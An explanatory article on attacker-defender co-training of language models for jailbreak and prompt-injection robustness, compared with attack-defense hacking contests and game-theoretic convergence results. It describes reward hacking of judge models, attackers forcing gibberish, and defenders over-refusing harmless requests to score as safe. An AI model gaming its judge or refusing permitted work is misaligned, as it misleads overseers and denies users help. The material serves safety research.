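# What competitive attack-defense exercises reveal about co-evolving AI attackers and defenders

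## What attack-defense contests and co-trained models are

An attack-defense contest is a computer-security competition in which every team runs the same flawed programs, attacks the other teams' copies and defends its own. It is a form of capture the flag. The flags are strings of text that the organizers hide inside the programs, and a team shows that it broke into a rival's copy by handing in the rival's flag. The format comes from war games in military and hacker communities and is the earliest kind of capture the flag, according to *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021). The DEF CON security conference has hosted a well-known event since 1996.

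Co-training sets up a similar contest between AI models. An attacker model earns reward for causing a failure, a defender model earns reward for resisting while still doing its task, and training updates each in response to the other. Developers hope this produces a defender that can withstand attackers it hasn't trained against, but the two models may learn only to counter each other's usual tactics and exploit scoring errors.

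### One round for one team

*Playing a CTF*, a guide for players of an attack-defense contest called ENOWARS, describes the usual equipment. Each team receives a virtual machine, the "vulnbox", which runs all the contest's services. One service might be a website where people keep private notes, with a mistake in its code that lets any visitor read anyone's notes. The network between teams stays closed for the first hour while each team gets its machine running and studies the code.

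Once play begins, the organizers' gameserver, a program that acts as referee, saves a flag on the site as a note, as a customer would, and later checks that the note is still there. It doesn't attack anyone, and it can find the note because it holds a token that rival teams lack. At RabaCTF, another contest of this type, a new round or "tick" starts every two minutes, and the checking program looks for the flags it planted over the last five ticks.

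A rival that spots the mistake reads the note, copies the flag and submits it for points. New flags keep arriving, so the rival writes a script that repeats the theft every few minutes against every team that hasn't fixed the mistake. A team under attack has to find the mistake and rewrite the code so that only a note's owner can open it. If the repair is right, the script can no longer get that team's flags.

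Switching the site off would also stop the theft, with far less work. Contest rules usually prevent this by giving points only while services remain active, as Janse van Rensburg and Baker explain. In ENOWARS, a team also can't block everyone except the gameserver, because the contest disguises the origin of all traffic. The gameserver's requests look like those of rival teams, so the repaired site has to keep serving both.

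Availability is the share of the organizers' checks in which a service works correctly. Under the rules for AI agents in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a checker runs every 60 seconds and reports whether a service is healthy, works but has lost its flags, works only in part, or is unreachable. It also has a code for a failure of the checker itself. Scoring can also go wrong, as at the 2018 DEF CON contest, where the organizers found a bug in their score computation after the first day. Correcting it changed some of the rankings below sixth place.

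That contest kept services working in a different way. Its organizers, Order of the Overflow, gave no points for uptime, according to their published rules, *A New Order for a New Era*. They ran all the machines themselves, tested each repair before installing it, and reversed any repair that turned out to break the service. They also capped the number of bytes a team could change in most services, to discourage all-purpose shields that block attacks without fixing the flaw.

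### Contests without a live opponent

Most capture-the-flag events are puzzle contests, which players call "jeopardy" contests. Teams work through separate challenges, each of which yields a flag when solved. The challenges don't change during the event, and teams cannot interfere with each other's progress.

AI systems now do very well at puzzle contests. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a report by the makers of a system of the same name, gives the system's results in five contest series. In one of them, Neurogrid, it captured 41 of 45 flags and won the $50,000 top prize. The makers conclude that puzzle contests are a solved game and that the field should switch to attack-defense. They have a product to promote, but the argument for switching does not depend on their system's ranking, because a fixed puzzle cannot test how a system responds to an opponent who adapts to its last move.

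Find-and-fix contests come closer to defensive work but still lack an opponent who responds. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, entrants built cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software flaws without human help. No rival team then tried to get past the repairs. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, in 2016, did set automatic systems against one another in a live contest. Exploit contests, in which people hunt for unknown flaws in real, widely used software, produce valuable discoveries but have no opponent who patches during the event.

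### One round of co-training

Co-training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces some behavior, receives a numerical reward for it, and is adjusted slightly to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, an example in which a single round is easy to follow.

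Each round starts from a seed, a plain request that may be harmful (such as asking for a program that deletes government files) or harmless (such as asking for one that reads public files). In the attacker's role, the model rewrites the seed to make a harmful request stealthier, or to make a harmless one look suspicious without changing its purpose. In the defender's role, the same model answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A judge, the program or model that decides whether an attack or a defense succeeded, then determines whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for giving a safe answer and, separately, for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one. The attacker's rewards are the opposite of the defender's on both counts. Training then updates the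 model in both roles, and the next round begins.

The harmless requests serve the same purpose as the contest's service check. Without them, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing every request. Refusing harmless requests, called over-refusal, is the language-model equivalent of taking the website offline.

Designs differ in which models are updated and when. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train two separate models at the same time, partly because they argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also use two models but train them in turn, freezing the defender while the attacker learns and then the reverse. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker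 trained against a population of defenders.

Co-training differs most from contests in its judge. A contest's gameserver checks whether two strings match. In co-training, the judge is often a language model with a scoring guide; Bullwinkel and colleagues use GPT-4.1. Paulus and colleagues point out that safety judgments have no ground truth to check against and that a judge's scores are inconsistent across contexts. Both problems make it more likely that a model will reward hack, earning its reward through a scoring error instead of the intended behavior.

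They also show how a poorly chosen reward can spoil the game even when the judge follows its instructions. If the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender answers badly, it can keep winning by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps an honest user nor properly refuses a dishonest one. The defender then gets no useful practice against real attacks. Their own design rewards the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

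Most of this research studies two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to withhold. A prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, or in a lower-priority message, to make the model disobey its legitimate instructions. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when it comes from the user and tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when it sits in outside material such as a web page or a tool's output. A model facing an indirect injection is normally in the middle of a task, so Wallace and colleagues reward their defenders for resisting the attack and finishing the task. The attacker receives zero reward if its attack changes something a real outsider could not have reached.

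The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts or test cases in which the attack succeeds. In one of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it works, whereas OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's public summary of the same project, averages over all attempts. An attacker that tries ten times in each of ten test cases and succeeds exactly once in each scores 100 percent by the first count and 10 percent by the second.

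### Robustness and narrow mutual exploitation

Here, a co-trained defender counts as robust if held-out attackers, meaning people or AI systems it did not face in training, fail against it while it can still do its normal work. To test this, researchers stop updating the defender, introduce a new attacker, and measure how often attacks succeed and how often the defender still completes harmless tasks. Both rates need a baseline, such as the same model's rates before co-training. The hardest version of the test uses an adaptive attacker, which adjusts to the particular defense it faces.

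In narrow mutual exploitation, each side improves only against its training partner or by exploiting errors in the scoring. The gains vanish when the models face a new opponent or a better judge scores them. Results from the training run alone cannot distinguish this from robustness, because the defender's record against its partner may improve in either case.

*CoDeL* (2026), a paper on co-trained defenses against indirect prompt injection, argues that such a defender is worth training only if what it learned also works against attacks it did not train on. The researchers trained a defender on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, then tested it, without retraining, against two collections of adaptive attacks. Attacks from the first, AutoDojo, succeeded 8.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.9 percent against the best competing defense. This is evidence that the defender is robust,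 not just well matched to the attacker it trained with. The evidence is limited, though, because both collections build on AgentDojo, so the defender faced new attacks in a familiar environment.

Researchers can test a trained attacker with a new judge as well as a new opponent. Bullwinkel and colleagues train their models with GPT-4.1's scores as the reward, but they measure the attackers' final success with a different classifier and also test the attackers on three target models not used in training. An attacker that still succeeds in these tests has learned more than how to exploit the weaknesses of one training partner or one judge.

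The condition about function is easy to neglect. OpenAI observes that "a model that does less is naturally harder to attack," so a low attack success rate may reflect only that the model does less. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, a different paper on the contest system of that name, include the condition in their definitions of defense for matches between AI agents. The loosest standard requires only patching a flaw. "Operational defense" also requires full availability, and "complete defense" requires both of these and that no enemy gets in. Even the strictest standard, as they acknowledge, includes matches in which the opponent never found the flaw, so a defender's clean record may be due to a weak attacker.

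Researchers disagree about what causes narrowness. Liu and colleagues blame the older practice of training attacker and defender separately, which they say leads to "overfitting to each other's flaws", and propose training them simultaneously instead. Wallace and colleagues think simultaneous training carries the same risk when the attacker faces a single defender, so they use many. Bullwinkel and colleagues report diversity collapse in their co-training, in which the attacker came to produce fewer kinds of attack. This may leave the defender unprepared for the rest. Training both sides together evidently doesn't always prevent narrowness, and the variety of opponents and attacks seems to matter at least as much.

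### Who adapts, and when

Contests and co-training both involve adaptation, but on different time scales. During a contest, a team patches the hole that a rival used, and the rival looks for another. Recorded network traffic speeds this up because teams can copy attacks from it, so the Order of the Overflow withheld each service's traffic until several teams had heavily exploited the service or play on it had settled. An AI agent can also change tactics during a match as new information enters its working context, but the underlying model doesn't change.

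Between contests, teams study what happened and rebuild their tools, and organizers encourage this. For example, FAUST CTF, a nine-hour attack-defense contest in September 2025 with 140 teams listed on CTFtime (2025), offered 64 euros per service to the first team that exploited it and wrote up how. This learning can be deep, but it is slow. Team members and rules also change between contests, so a better result the following year is hard to attribute to any one change.

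In training, the model itself changes after its attempts are scored. GPT-Red works on two of these time scales. Within a single exercise, the attacker can send the defender a message, read the response and revise its attack. After the exercise, the training algorithm updates both models based on how well the final attack worked.

Most contest evidence bears on co-training only indirectly. Balassone and colleagues, for example, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each with Claude Sonnet 4 attacking and defending on both sides, and did no training. Such matches can show whether finished systems hold up under live pressure, whether their repairs keep services running, and which shortcuts a scoring rule rewards, but not how thousands of updates against one partner would change a model. Find-and-fix contests provide even less evidence about adaptation, though they are a good measure of whether automatic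 repairs are correct.

Game theory can prove what would hold if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own, but whether a real training run reaches one has to be tested. Co-training experiments show the process directly, usually with small models and with tests and judges that the experimenters chose. Trials in which outside attackers face a frozen defender come closest to the definition of robustness. A failed attack in such a trial is more informative when the attacker had more skill, time and attempts, while a single reliable break is enough to refute a claim of general resistance.

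## What game theory says about training attackers and defenders together

Liu and colleagues model the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The attacker sends a prompt x, the defender gives a reply y, and a judge assigns the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1. A safe reply scores zero or more, depending on how good an answer it is. Training pushes the defender toward the highest possible average score and the attacker toward the lowest:

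min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[r(x, y)]

Here E stands for the average over the prompts the attacker sends and the replies the defender gives.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which means the judge rates it safe. This includes prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. Testing could not establish this, because a test can try only some of the prompts.

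### The proof and its assumptions

The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal always scores zero, because it is safe but unhelpful. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the defender's average score down to −1. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the average must already be −1. But then the defender could raise it to zero by refusing everything. An equilibrium rules out such a gain, so no such prompt exists.

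"Safe" here means only that the judge gave a passing score. The theorem therefore doesn't protect against reward hacking, because a harmful reply can still count as safe if the judge overrates that kind of reply.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, whereas language models usually pick their replies partly at random. For such a model, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. A model that gives a perfect reply half the time and an unsafe one the other half meets that condition. Dropping the unsafe reply would help the defender only if the attacker sent that prompt, and at equilibrium the attacker may never send it.

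Scoring every refusal as zero makes the theorem easy to prove but weakens its guarantee. Suppose refusal is the best safe answer to some harmful request. An attacker that always sends that request and a defender that refuses everything are in equilibrium, since neither can improve its score alone. The guarantee can therefore be met by a defender that is perfectly safe but useless.

In practice, the penalty for over-refusal discourages a defender that refuses everything. Liu and colleagues also reward both roles for following a set format, and the attacker for keeping the original request's intent. These rewards would break the zero-sum structure, so in an appendix they treat the format and intent requirements as limits on the strategies each side may use. Valid attackers must remain able to write harmless prompts, and valid defenders "must not refuse benign queries". They write that Theorem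 1 still applies "verbatim", but its proof relies on the defender that refuses everything, which these limits rule out. A replacement would have to refuse every harmful request and help with every harmless one, and it isn't clear that any real model can do this.

The theorem can also be repaired by considering how the rewards add up. The defender gains or loses h depending on whether its reply is harmless, and f depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply. If h is larger than f, every harmless reply has a positive total, even a needless refusal, and every harmful reply has a negative one. A defender that refuses everything then scores above zero on every prompt, so the original proof works as long as the rules allow that defender. If f is larger, a harmful reply to a harmless request can have a positive total, so a positive score no longer guarantees that a reply is safe.

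Training also enforces the limits on format and intent only approximately, by subtracting a penalty for violations, because nobody can enforce them exactly on a neural network. The appendix cites standard results showing that the error stays bounded if the penalty is large enough, and disappears only as the penalty grows without limit.

The proof also assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt. The appendix narrows this to valid attackers, and a trained attacker has even fewer options. It starts from a fixed collection of requests, and training penalizes it for drifting far from the original model's writing style. Paulus and colleagues use a similar penalty and accept that it limits them to natural-language attacks, leaving other kinds to a separate filter. If the attacker never produces some type of attack, training never rewards the defender for resisting it.

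Finally, the theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". Paulus and colleagues show that their own game, which is not zero-sum, has exactly one equilibrium. They reason that the best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the defender has a single best strategy and the attacker has a single best response to that strategy. This holds for a defender that can adjust its reply to each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that fixes one reply may make another worse. Their equilibrium also isn't perfectly safe, because the penalty for drifting from the original model leaves some probability on every reply that model might have given.

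### A game that never settles

A small example shows what can happen when better protection in one place means worse protection elsewhere. Suppose there are three types of attack, A, B and C, and the defender can guard against only one at a time. An attack fails if the defender is guarding against it; otherwise it succeeds and the defender loses one point.

When an attacker and a defender each respond only to the other's last move, they can cycle forever without improving. The defender guards against attack A, so the attacker switches to B. The defender then guards against B, the attacker moves to C, and once the defender guards against C, the attacker returns to A. The cycle continues because whichever side just lost does better by switching. The hundredth defender is no stronger than the first, although the training log appears to show progress because each new defender stops the attack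 that beat the previous one.

The game has an equilibrium in which both sides choose among the three types at random with equal probability. Neither side can do better by changing its own odds. The guard then matches the attack one time in three, so two thirds of attacks succeed. A training run that converged perfectly would therefore produce a defender that usually fails. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because this defender has no reply that is always safe.

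Now give it one by letting the defender close the service, which stops every attack but has a cost of its own.

| Cost of closing | Defender's best play | Defender's average loss | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | Close | 0.5 | None |
| 0.8 | Stay open and guard at random | About 0.67 | Two thirds |

When closing carries no penalty, the example matches the assumption behind Theorem 1, and the defender is safe but serves nobody. Closing remains the best play until its penalty exceeds two thirds of a point, the average loss from staying open. Penalties for downtime and over-refusal therefore need to be large enough that doing no work isn't the defender's best option.

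A higher penalty for closing the service keeps it open but doesn't make it safer. In the example, increasing the penalty from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the share of successful attacks from zero to two thirds. The right penalty also depends on how good the defense is. With ten types of attack and still only one guard, an open service loses 0.9 points on average, so closing is again the best play even at a penalty of 0.8. A defender that could guard against two of the original three types would lose only a third of a point on average and would stay open at a penalty of 0.5.

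### Why averages can converge

The endless chase happens because each side responds only to the other's last move. In fictitious play, a method George Brown proposed in 1949, each player responds to the opponent's whole record. In the example, the attacker uses whichever type the defender has guarded least often, and the defender guards against whichever type the attacker has used most. Under last-move play, the two sides can chase each other between A and B forever and never try C. Fictitious play prevents this because the attacker can see from the full record that the defender has never guarded C.

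Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. If a side mixes its moves in the proportions it has used so far, it can guarantee itself a certain average result whatever the other side does. The value of the game, which is the average result at equilibrium, lies between the two sides' guarantees, and Robinson showed that the gap between them shrinks to zero as play continues.

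The proof builds up from smaller games to larger ones and divides play into long stretches. If some move is never a best answer during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, where the result already holds and the total gap grows slowly. If every move is a best answer at some point during the stretch, the total gap at the end is at most a fixed multiple of the stretch's length. Either way, the total gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap per round goes to zero.

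The average of each side's moves converges, but the current moves may keep changing forever. In each round, the defender in the example still guards against just one type of attack, so an attacker that knows which type can always succeed by using another. To get the benefit of the average, a developer would have to keep the past defenders and pick one at random each time. A developer who keeps only the newest model, as is common in training, loses that protection. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) treats convergence of the round-by-round strategies as a separate, stronger requirement and gives a modified method that achieves it.

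Even the averages can converge very slowly. In 1959 Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds would halve it. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it relied on unfavorable choices between equally good moves. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten moves per player in which halving the gap takes about eight times as many rounds, however the players choose between equally good moves.

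Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that there is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. They build ever larger games from rock-paper-scissors. One with 116 moves per player needs about a thousand times as many rounds to halve the gap. These games are designed to be slow, and ordinary ones may be much faster, but there are far more than 116 possible attacks on a language model.

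Robinson's proof also covers only zero-sum games. Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training isn't one, since the attacker's and defender's goals are not exact opposites. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists proofs that, outside zero-sum games, fictitious play converges in some classes of game and fails to converge in others.

### Training against a population

Fictitious play suggests that players can avoid chasing the latest opponent by also training against old ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured the problem in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by repeating the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then pairing players from different runs. In a game of laser tag, these pairs earned 34.2 percent less in total than players that had trained together. On a larger map where players could see less,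 the loss was 71.7 percent.

Two other games, one about gathering apples and one about finding a path, showed almost no loss, so the problem depends on how much the players' strategies affect each other. The laser-tag figures are also an imperfect guide to attack and defense because they add up both players' points, and a player who is hit loses no points. Some of the loss may therefore come from poorer coordination.

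Their remedy, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing collection of strategies for each side. It trains each new strategy against a mixture of the opponent's earlier ones, then adds it to the collection. Older methods differ only in the mixture they use. Putting all the weight on the opponent's latest strategy gives the endless chase from the example, and equal weights give fictitious play. Weights taken from the equilibrium among the strategies found so far give double oracle. A faster, approximate version of their approach cut the laser-tag losses to 5.5 and 15.0 percent.

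Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, but it may have to find every strategy first. This happens in rock-paper-scissors and in the three-attack example, where a population without a C attacker gives the defender no reason to guard against C. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that training only against equilibrium strategies leaves a player unprepared for situations those strategies never reach. They therefore give every stored strategy at least a small chance of being chosen as the opponent.

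Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when training needs a population of players. Self-play works if the game is transitive, meaning that a single rating for each player determines who beats whom, so a player that beats its latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, a player's losses to some opponents always offset its wins against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. According to *A-PSRO* (2023), real games typically have both, and learning by small improvements often stalls in the cyclic part.

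Since a cyclic game has no best player, Balduzzi and colleagues aim to improve the population as a whole. Their algorithm trains each useful player against the opponents it already beats or ties, which makes the players more distinct. Training players against opponents that beat them makes the population more alike, as when rock trains against paper and becomes more like scissors. In two games about dividing limited resources, populations trained with their algorithm beat those from ordinary self-play.

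The theory covers symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies, so it doesn't transfer directly to attacker and defender models. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude another well-known kind of adversarial training because it isn't symmetric. The theory is a better fit for contests in which every team both attacks and defends.

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a failure in which every player has its own peculiar weakness, and the algorithm fills the population with specialists that each exploit one opponent. They note that a limited population can hide a cycle. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Similarly, a defender that beats every attacker in its training population may still lose to a type of attacker that population lacks.

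### When to attack, patch or hold back

Unlike a player who finds a good move in any of these games, a contest team that discovers a flaw has a reason to hide it, because using it may reveal it to rivals. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models the team's choice to attack, patch or hold back. Rivals may detect an attack and reuse it, or study a patch and work out the flaw it fixes. Holding back reveals nothing, but a rival may find the same flaw in the meantime.

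Bao and colleagues model a game between two players, neither of whom knows whether the other has found a given flaw. The players differ in how likely they are to discover it, how often they can copy an attack they have suffered, how fast they patch, how long they need to turn a patch into an attack, and how much they gain from attacking. The game's equilibrium gives each player a plan for each round.

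Patching first is better for a player with a lot to lose. In one example from Bao and colleagues, one player would gain 2 points per round by attacking, but its rival would gain 20 by striking back and had a 90 percent chance of copying any attack. The first player's best plan was to patch immediately. The rival needed 20 rounds to turn the patch into an attack, and the first player had finished patching by then, so neither attacked. Moore and colleagues had concluded from an earlier model that at least one side always attacks. Attacking at once is best when the rival can't copy attacks. When Bao and colleagues set the chance of copying to zero in the same example, both players attacked until the end.

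A player should wait to attack when a short delay makes the attack safer. In one example, the best plan was to patch, wait two rounds and then attack, because by then the player had protected its own machines and its slower rival had not. But once a patch is public, the other side should attack as soon as it knows how, because the player that released the patch already knows about the flaw and the attack won't reveal it.

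Co-training usually doesn't model this kind of patience. In the game that Liu and colleagues use, the attacker's reward depends only on the current round, so it gains nothing by saving an attack for later. An outside attacker can keep its best method secret until a defender is in use, so the defender can't train against it beforehand.

Bao and colleagues also tried their model on data from the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The third-placed team, Shellphish, had attacked and patched as soon as it could. They used the first 15 of 95 rounds to estimate each side's abilities, then used the model to choose Shellphish's later moves. The team's score rose from 254,452 to 268,543 points, which would have been enough for second place and another $250,000 in prize money. In a separate replay of the final rounds, the model withdrew some patches once there was data on how much they reduced availability.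 This resembles the three-attack example, where the defender compares the loss from closing with the expected loss from attacks.

The replay kept the other teams' moves unchanged, although real rivals might have responded to the new strategy. The model also treats each flaw separately and assumes that both players know each other's abilities. It leaves out bluffing, such as never attacking in order to look weak.

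## How attack-defense contests are scored, and what the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge showed

Most attack-defense contests score teams on flags taken, flags lost and uptime. How the rules score security and uptime determines whether a team gains by patching a flaw.

Points for captured flags reward a team for finding and exploiting flaws, so a team can't win just by guarding its own machine. Penalties for lost flags discourage teams from ignoring flaws in their own services. RabaCTF, for example, subtracts points each time a rival submits one of a team's flags. The availability term stops teams from protecting a service by breaking it. RabaCTF's organizers can also disqualify a team that deliberately or recklessly disables a critical service permanently.

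CBSCTF, another attack-defense contest, has a simple published rule. A team earns points on each service by stealing flags from rivals' copies, and it earns more from a rival that is further ahead on that service. It gets no points for defense. The rule then multiplies the points on each service by the share of time that the team kept it working:

total score = sum over all services of (points on the service × uptime)

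A repair that stops every attack can still lower a team's score if it breaks the service. Suppose a team has 2,000 points on the note-keeping website and 1,000 on a second service that always works. It repairs the website so that nobody can steal another flag, but the repair breaks the login page, and the site is down for half the contest. The website's 2,000 points shrink to 1,000, and the team's total falls by a third, from 3,000 to 2,000.

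Other contests add the parts of the score together. In NECCDL, where teams only defend, half the points come from keeping systems running and half from assigned tasks, and successful attacks take away up to 50 percent. A team whose systems are all down can still earn points from the tasks, whereas under CBSCTF's rule it would score zero.

Adding the scores for each part of a contest also lets the part with the biggest raw numbers decide the result, unless the rules prevent it. NCX, an attack-defense exercise, gives each of three parts a third of the total and scales each to the best team's result. If the leader has 5,000 attack points, a team with 3,500 gets 23 of the 33 points for attack. The Order of the Overflow fixed its weights in advance at 40 percent for attack, 40 percent for defense and 20 percent for separate challenges in which the best solutions earned points.

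### Seven machines and 82 programs

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge offers unusually good evidence of how a scoring rule affects play. DARPA promised in its *Event Information for Finalists* (2016) to put all contest data in the public domain, and the scoring's designers and several finalists later wrote about what happened.

The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven cyber reasoning systems remained. The machines were air-gapped, so their makers could only watch. Play lasted a little over nine hours and 96 rounds, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Some accounts give 95 because the first round was number zero.

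The organizers wrote 82 small network programs for the final and planted flaws in them. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system that offered only seven basic functions, compared with more than 300 in Linux. This spared the teams a lot of engineering, but the results come from software much simpler than most real services. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*.

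A typical round included about 15 programs. For each one, a system could submit a patched version, a filter for incoming network traffic, and attacks on rivals' copies. The organizers installed the patches and launched the attacks. A successful attack was a "proof of vulnerability", an input that proved a flaw was real by either crashing the program in a controlled way or reading secret data from its memory.

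When a team patched a program, the program went out of play for one round. The team scored zero on it in that round, while rivals could download the new version and look for remaining flaws. Teams could also see one another's traffic filters and total scores, and most of the traffic reaching their own machines, including attacks. The referee told each team whether its own attacks had worked, but not whether a rival's had. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), which describes the third-placed system, explains that the team received only indirect signs of successful attacks by rivals, such as crash reports, and found them hard to interpret.

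### How the points combined

In each round, a system's score on each program was:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who helped design the scoring, explain the terms in *House Rules*. Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two numbers. The first measured how many of the organizers' tests the patched program passed compared with the original. The second fell as the patch increased memory use, processor time, response time or disk space beyond a small allowance.

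Security was 2 if no rival broke the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose programs the system broke, so breaking two gave 1.33. Price and colleagues multiplied the terms because they didn't want a system to win by excelling at only one.

A system that kept a program working perfectly, resisted every attack and broke all six rivals earned 400 points. One that left the program alone earned 200 if nobody broke it and 100 if somebody did. A completely secure patch that halved availability earned 100, the same as leaving the flaw open to everyone.

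The 2015 qualifying round penalized inactivity much more heavily than the final did. The organizers tested each patch against attacks written by the program's authors, and a system whose patch stopped none of them scored zero. Price and colleagues left these prepared attacks out of the final because they expected patches to keep changing and the attacks to stop working. As a result, a system in the final lost points for a flaw only if a rival found it.

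### The standings, and a system that did nothing

Team Shellphish published the final scores along with their own counts of how many programs each system broke and how many it lost flags on.

| System (team) | Score | Programs it broke | Programs it lost flags on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
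| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish broke the most programs and lost flags on the fewest, yet it finished third. Xandra came second although it broke only four programs. It ranked first for security, second for availability and fourth for proving flaws, according to *Xandra*, by its makers Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018). *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by GrammaTech, which helped build Xandra, credits speed for much of the system's success in attack. Xandra found its working attacks early and could use them for many rounds.

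A security researcher who writes as fuzzyll (2016) calculated in *The Only Winning Move* that a machine that connected and then did nothing would have scored 258,500 points. That is 96 percent of Mayhem's score and would have been enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish made a slightly different calculation and got 255,678, which is also higher than their own system's score.

Both estimates assume that an attack that worked on any team would also have worked on the idle machine. They could still be too high, because some systems may have had attacks that failed only because every rival had already patched. Team Shellphish doubt this happened often, since Mayhem patched only ten programs, which made it an easy target for anyone with a working attack.

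Mayhem's results partly test how well an inactive machine would score, because a failure kept Mayhem offline for most of the second half. It captured its last flag in round 49. From round 50 onward, fuzzyll's figures add up to 125,028 points for Mayhem, almost the same as the 125,300 an inactive machine would have earned. Five of the six other systems earned less over the same rounds, and Xandra earned only about 1,500 points more, so Mayhem kept nearly all of its earlier lead.

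The order of the middle places is less informative than it looks. All teams should have had the same availability in a program's first round, because no one could patch it yet, but their averages ranged from 0.982 to 0.999, with Shellphish the lowest. Shellphish calculates that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' averages would make up a score difference of 3.2 percent, more than the gap between second and third place. Mayhem would still have won despite a measurement error of this size.

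### When a patch cost more than it saved

A team that patched a program nobody was attacking lost 200 points for the missed round. It then gained 100 points for every later round in which the patch stopped an attack, so the patch had to stop attacks in more than two rounds to produce a net gain. Price and colleagues report that rivals broke only 20 of the 82 programs, so patches to the other 62 had nothing to stop.

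Patching everything could still have gained points overall if every patch had been ready early and had worked perfectly. Counting each program once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 cases, and fuzzyll's totals imply that at least one attack succeeded in 259 of them. A system with no successful attacks of its own would have lost 16,400 points in missed rounds by patching all 82 programs, but could have saved up to 25,900.

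Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. Fewer than 2 percent had failed in these ways in tests on programs from the qualifying round, so the team had stopped checking patches for performance. Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points from the missed rounds alone, more than the gap between it and first place.

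Team Shellphish recalculated what its machine, Mechanical Phish, would have scored under other strategies, keeping every rival's moves the same. If the machine had attacked as it did but never patched, it would have scored 267,065 points and come second. Its attacks, the most successful in the contest, seem to have gained it about 11,400 points over the team's estimate for an idle machine. Its patching lost about 12,600 points, more than the attacks gained.

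In Shellphish's recalculation, the best alternative was to patch a program only after attacking it, which would have scored 271,506 points and taken first place. Rivals can probably find any flaw that the system finds, so its own successful attack is a reason to patch. Bao and colleagues also found, when they replayed the same contest, that a less hasty strategy would have done better. Shellphish's recalculation doesn't prove that the team would have won, because the margin was only about 1,500 points and rivals might have responded to the change.

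Mayhem was more selective about patching. Brumley (2018), the head of ForAllSecure, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a patch with 5 percent overhead might not be worth using unless someone seemed to be attacking. When there was no sign of an attack, Mayhem could leave the flawed original running. This was sensible under the contest's rules, where a stolen secret lost a team 100 points per round and harmed no customers.

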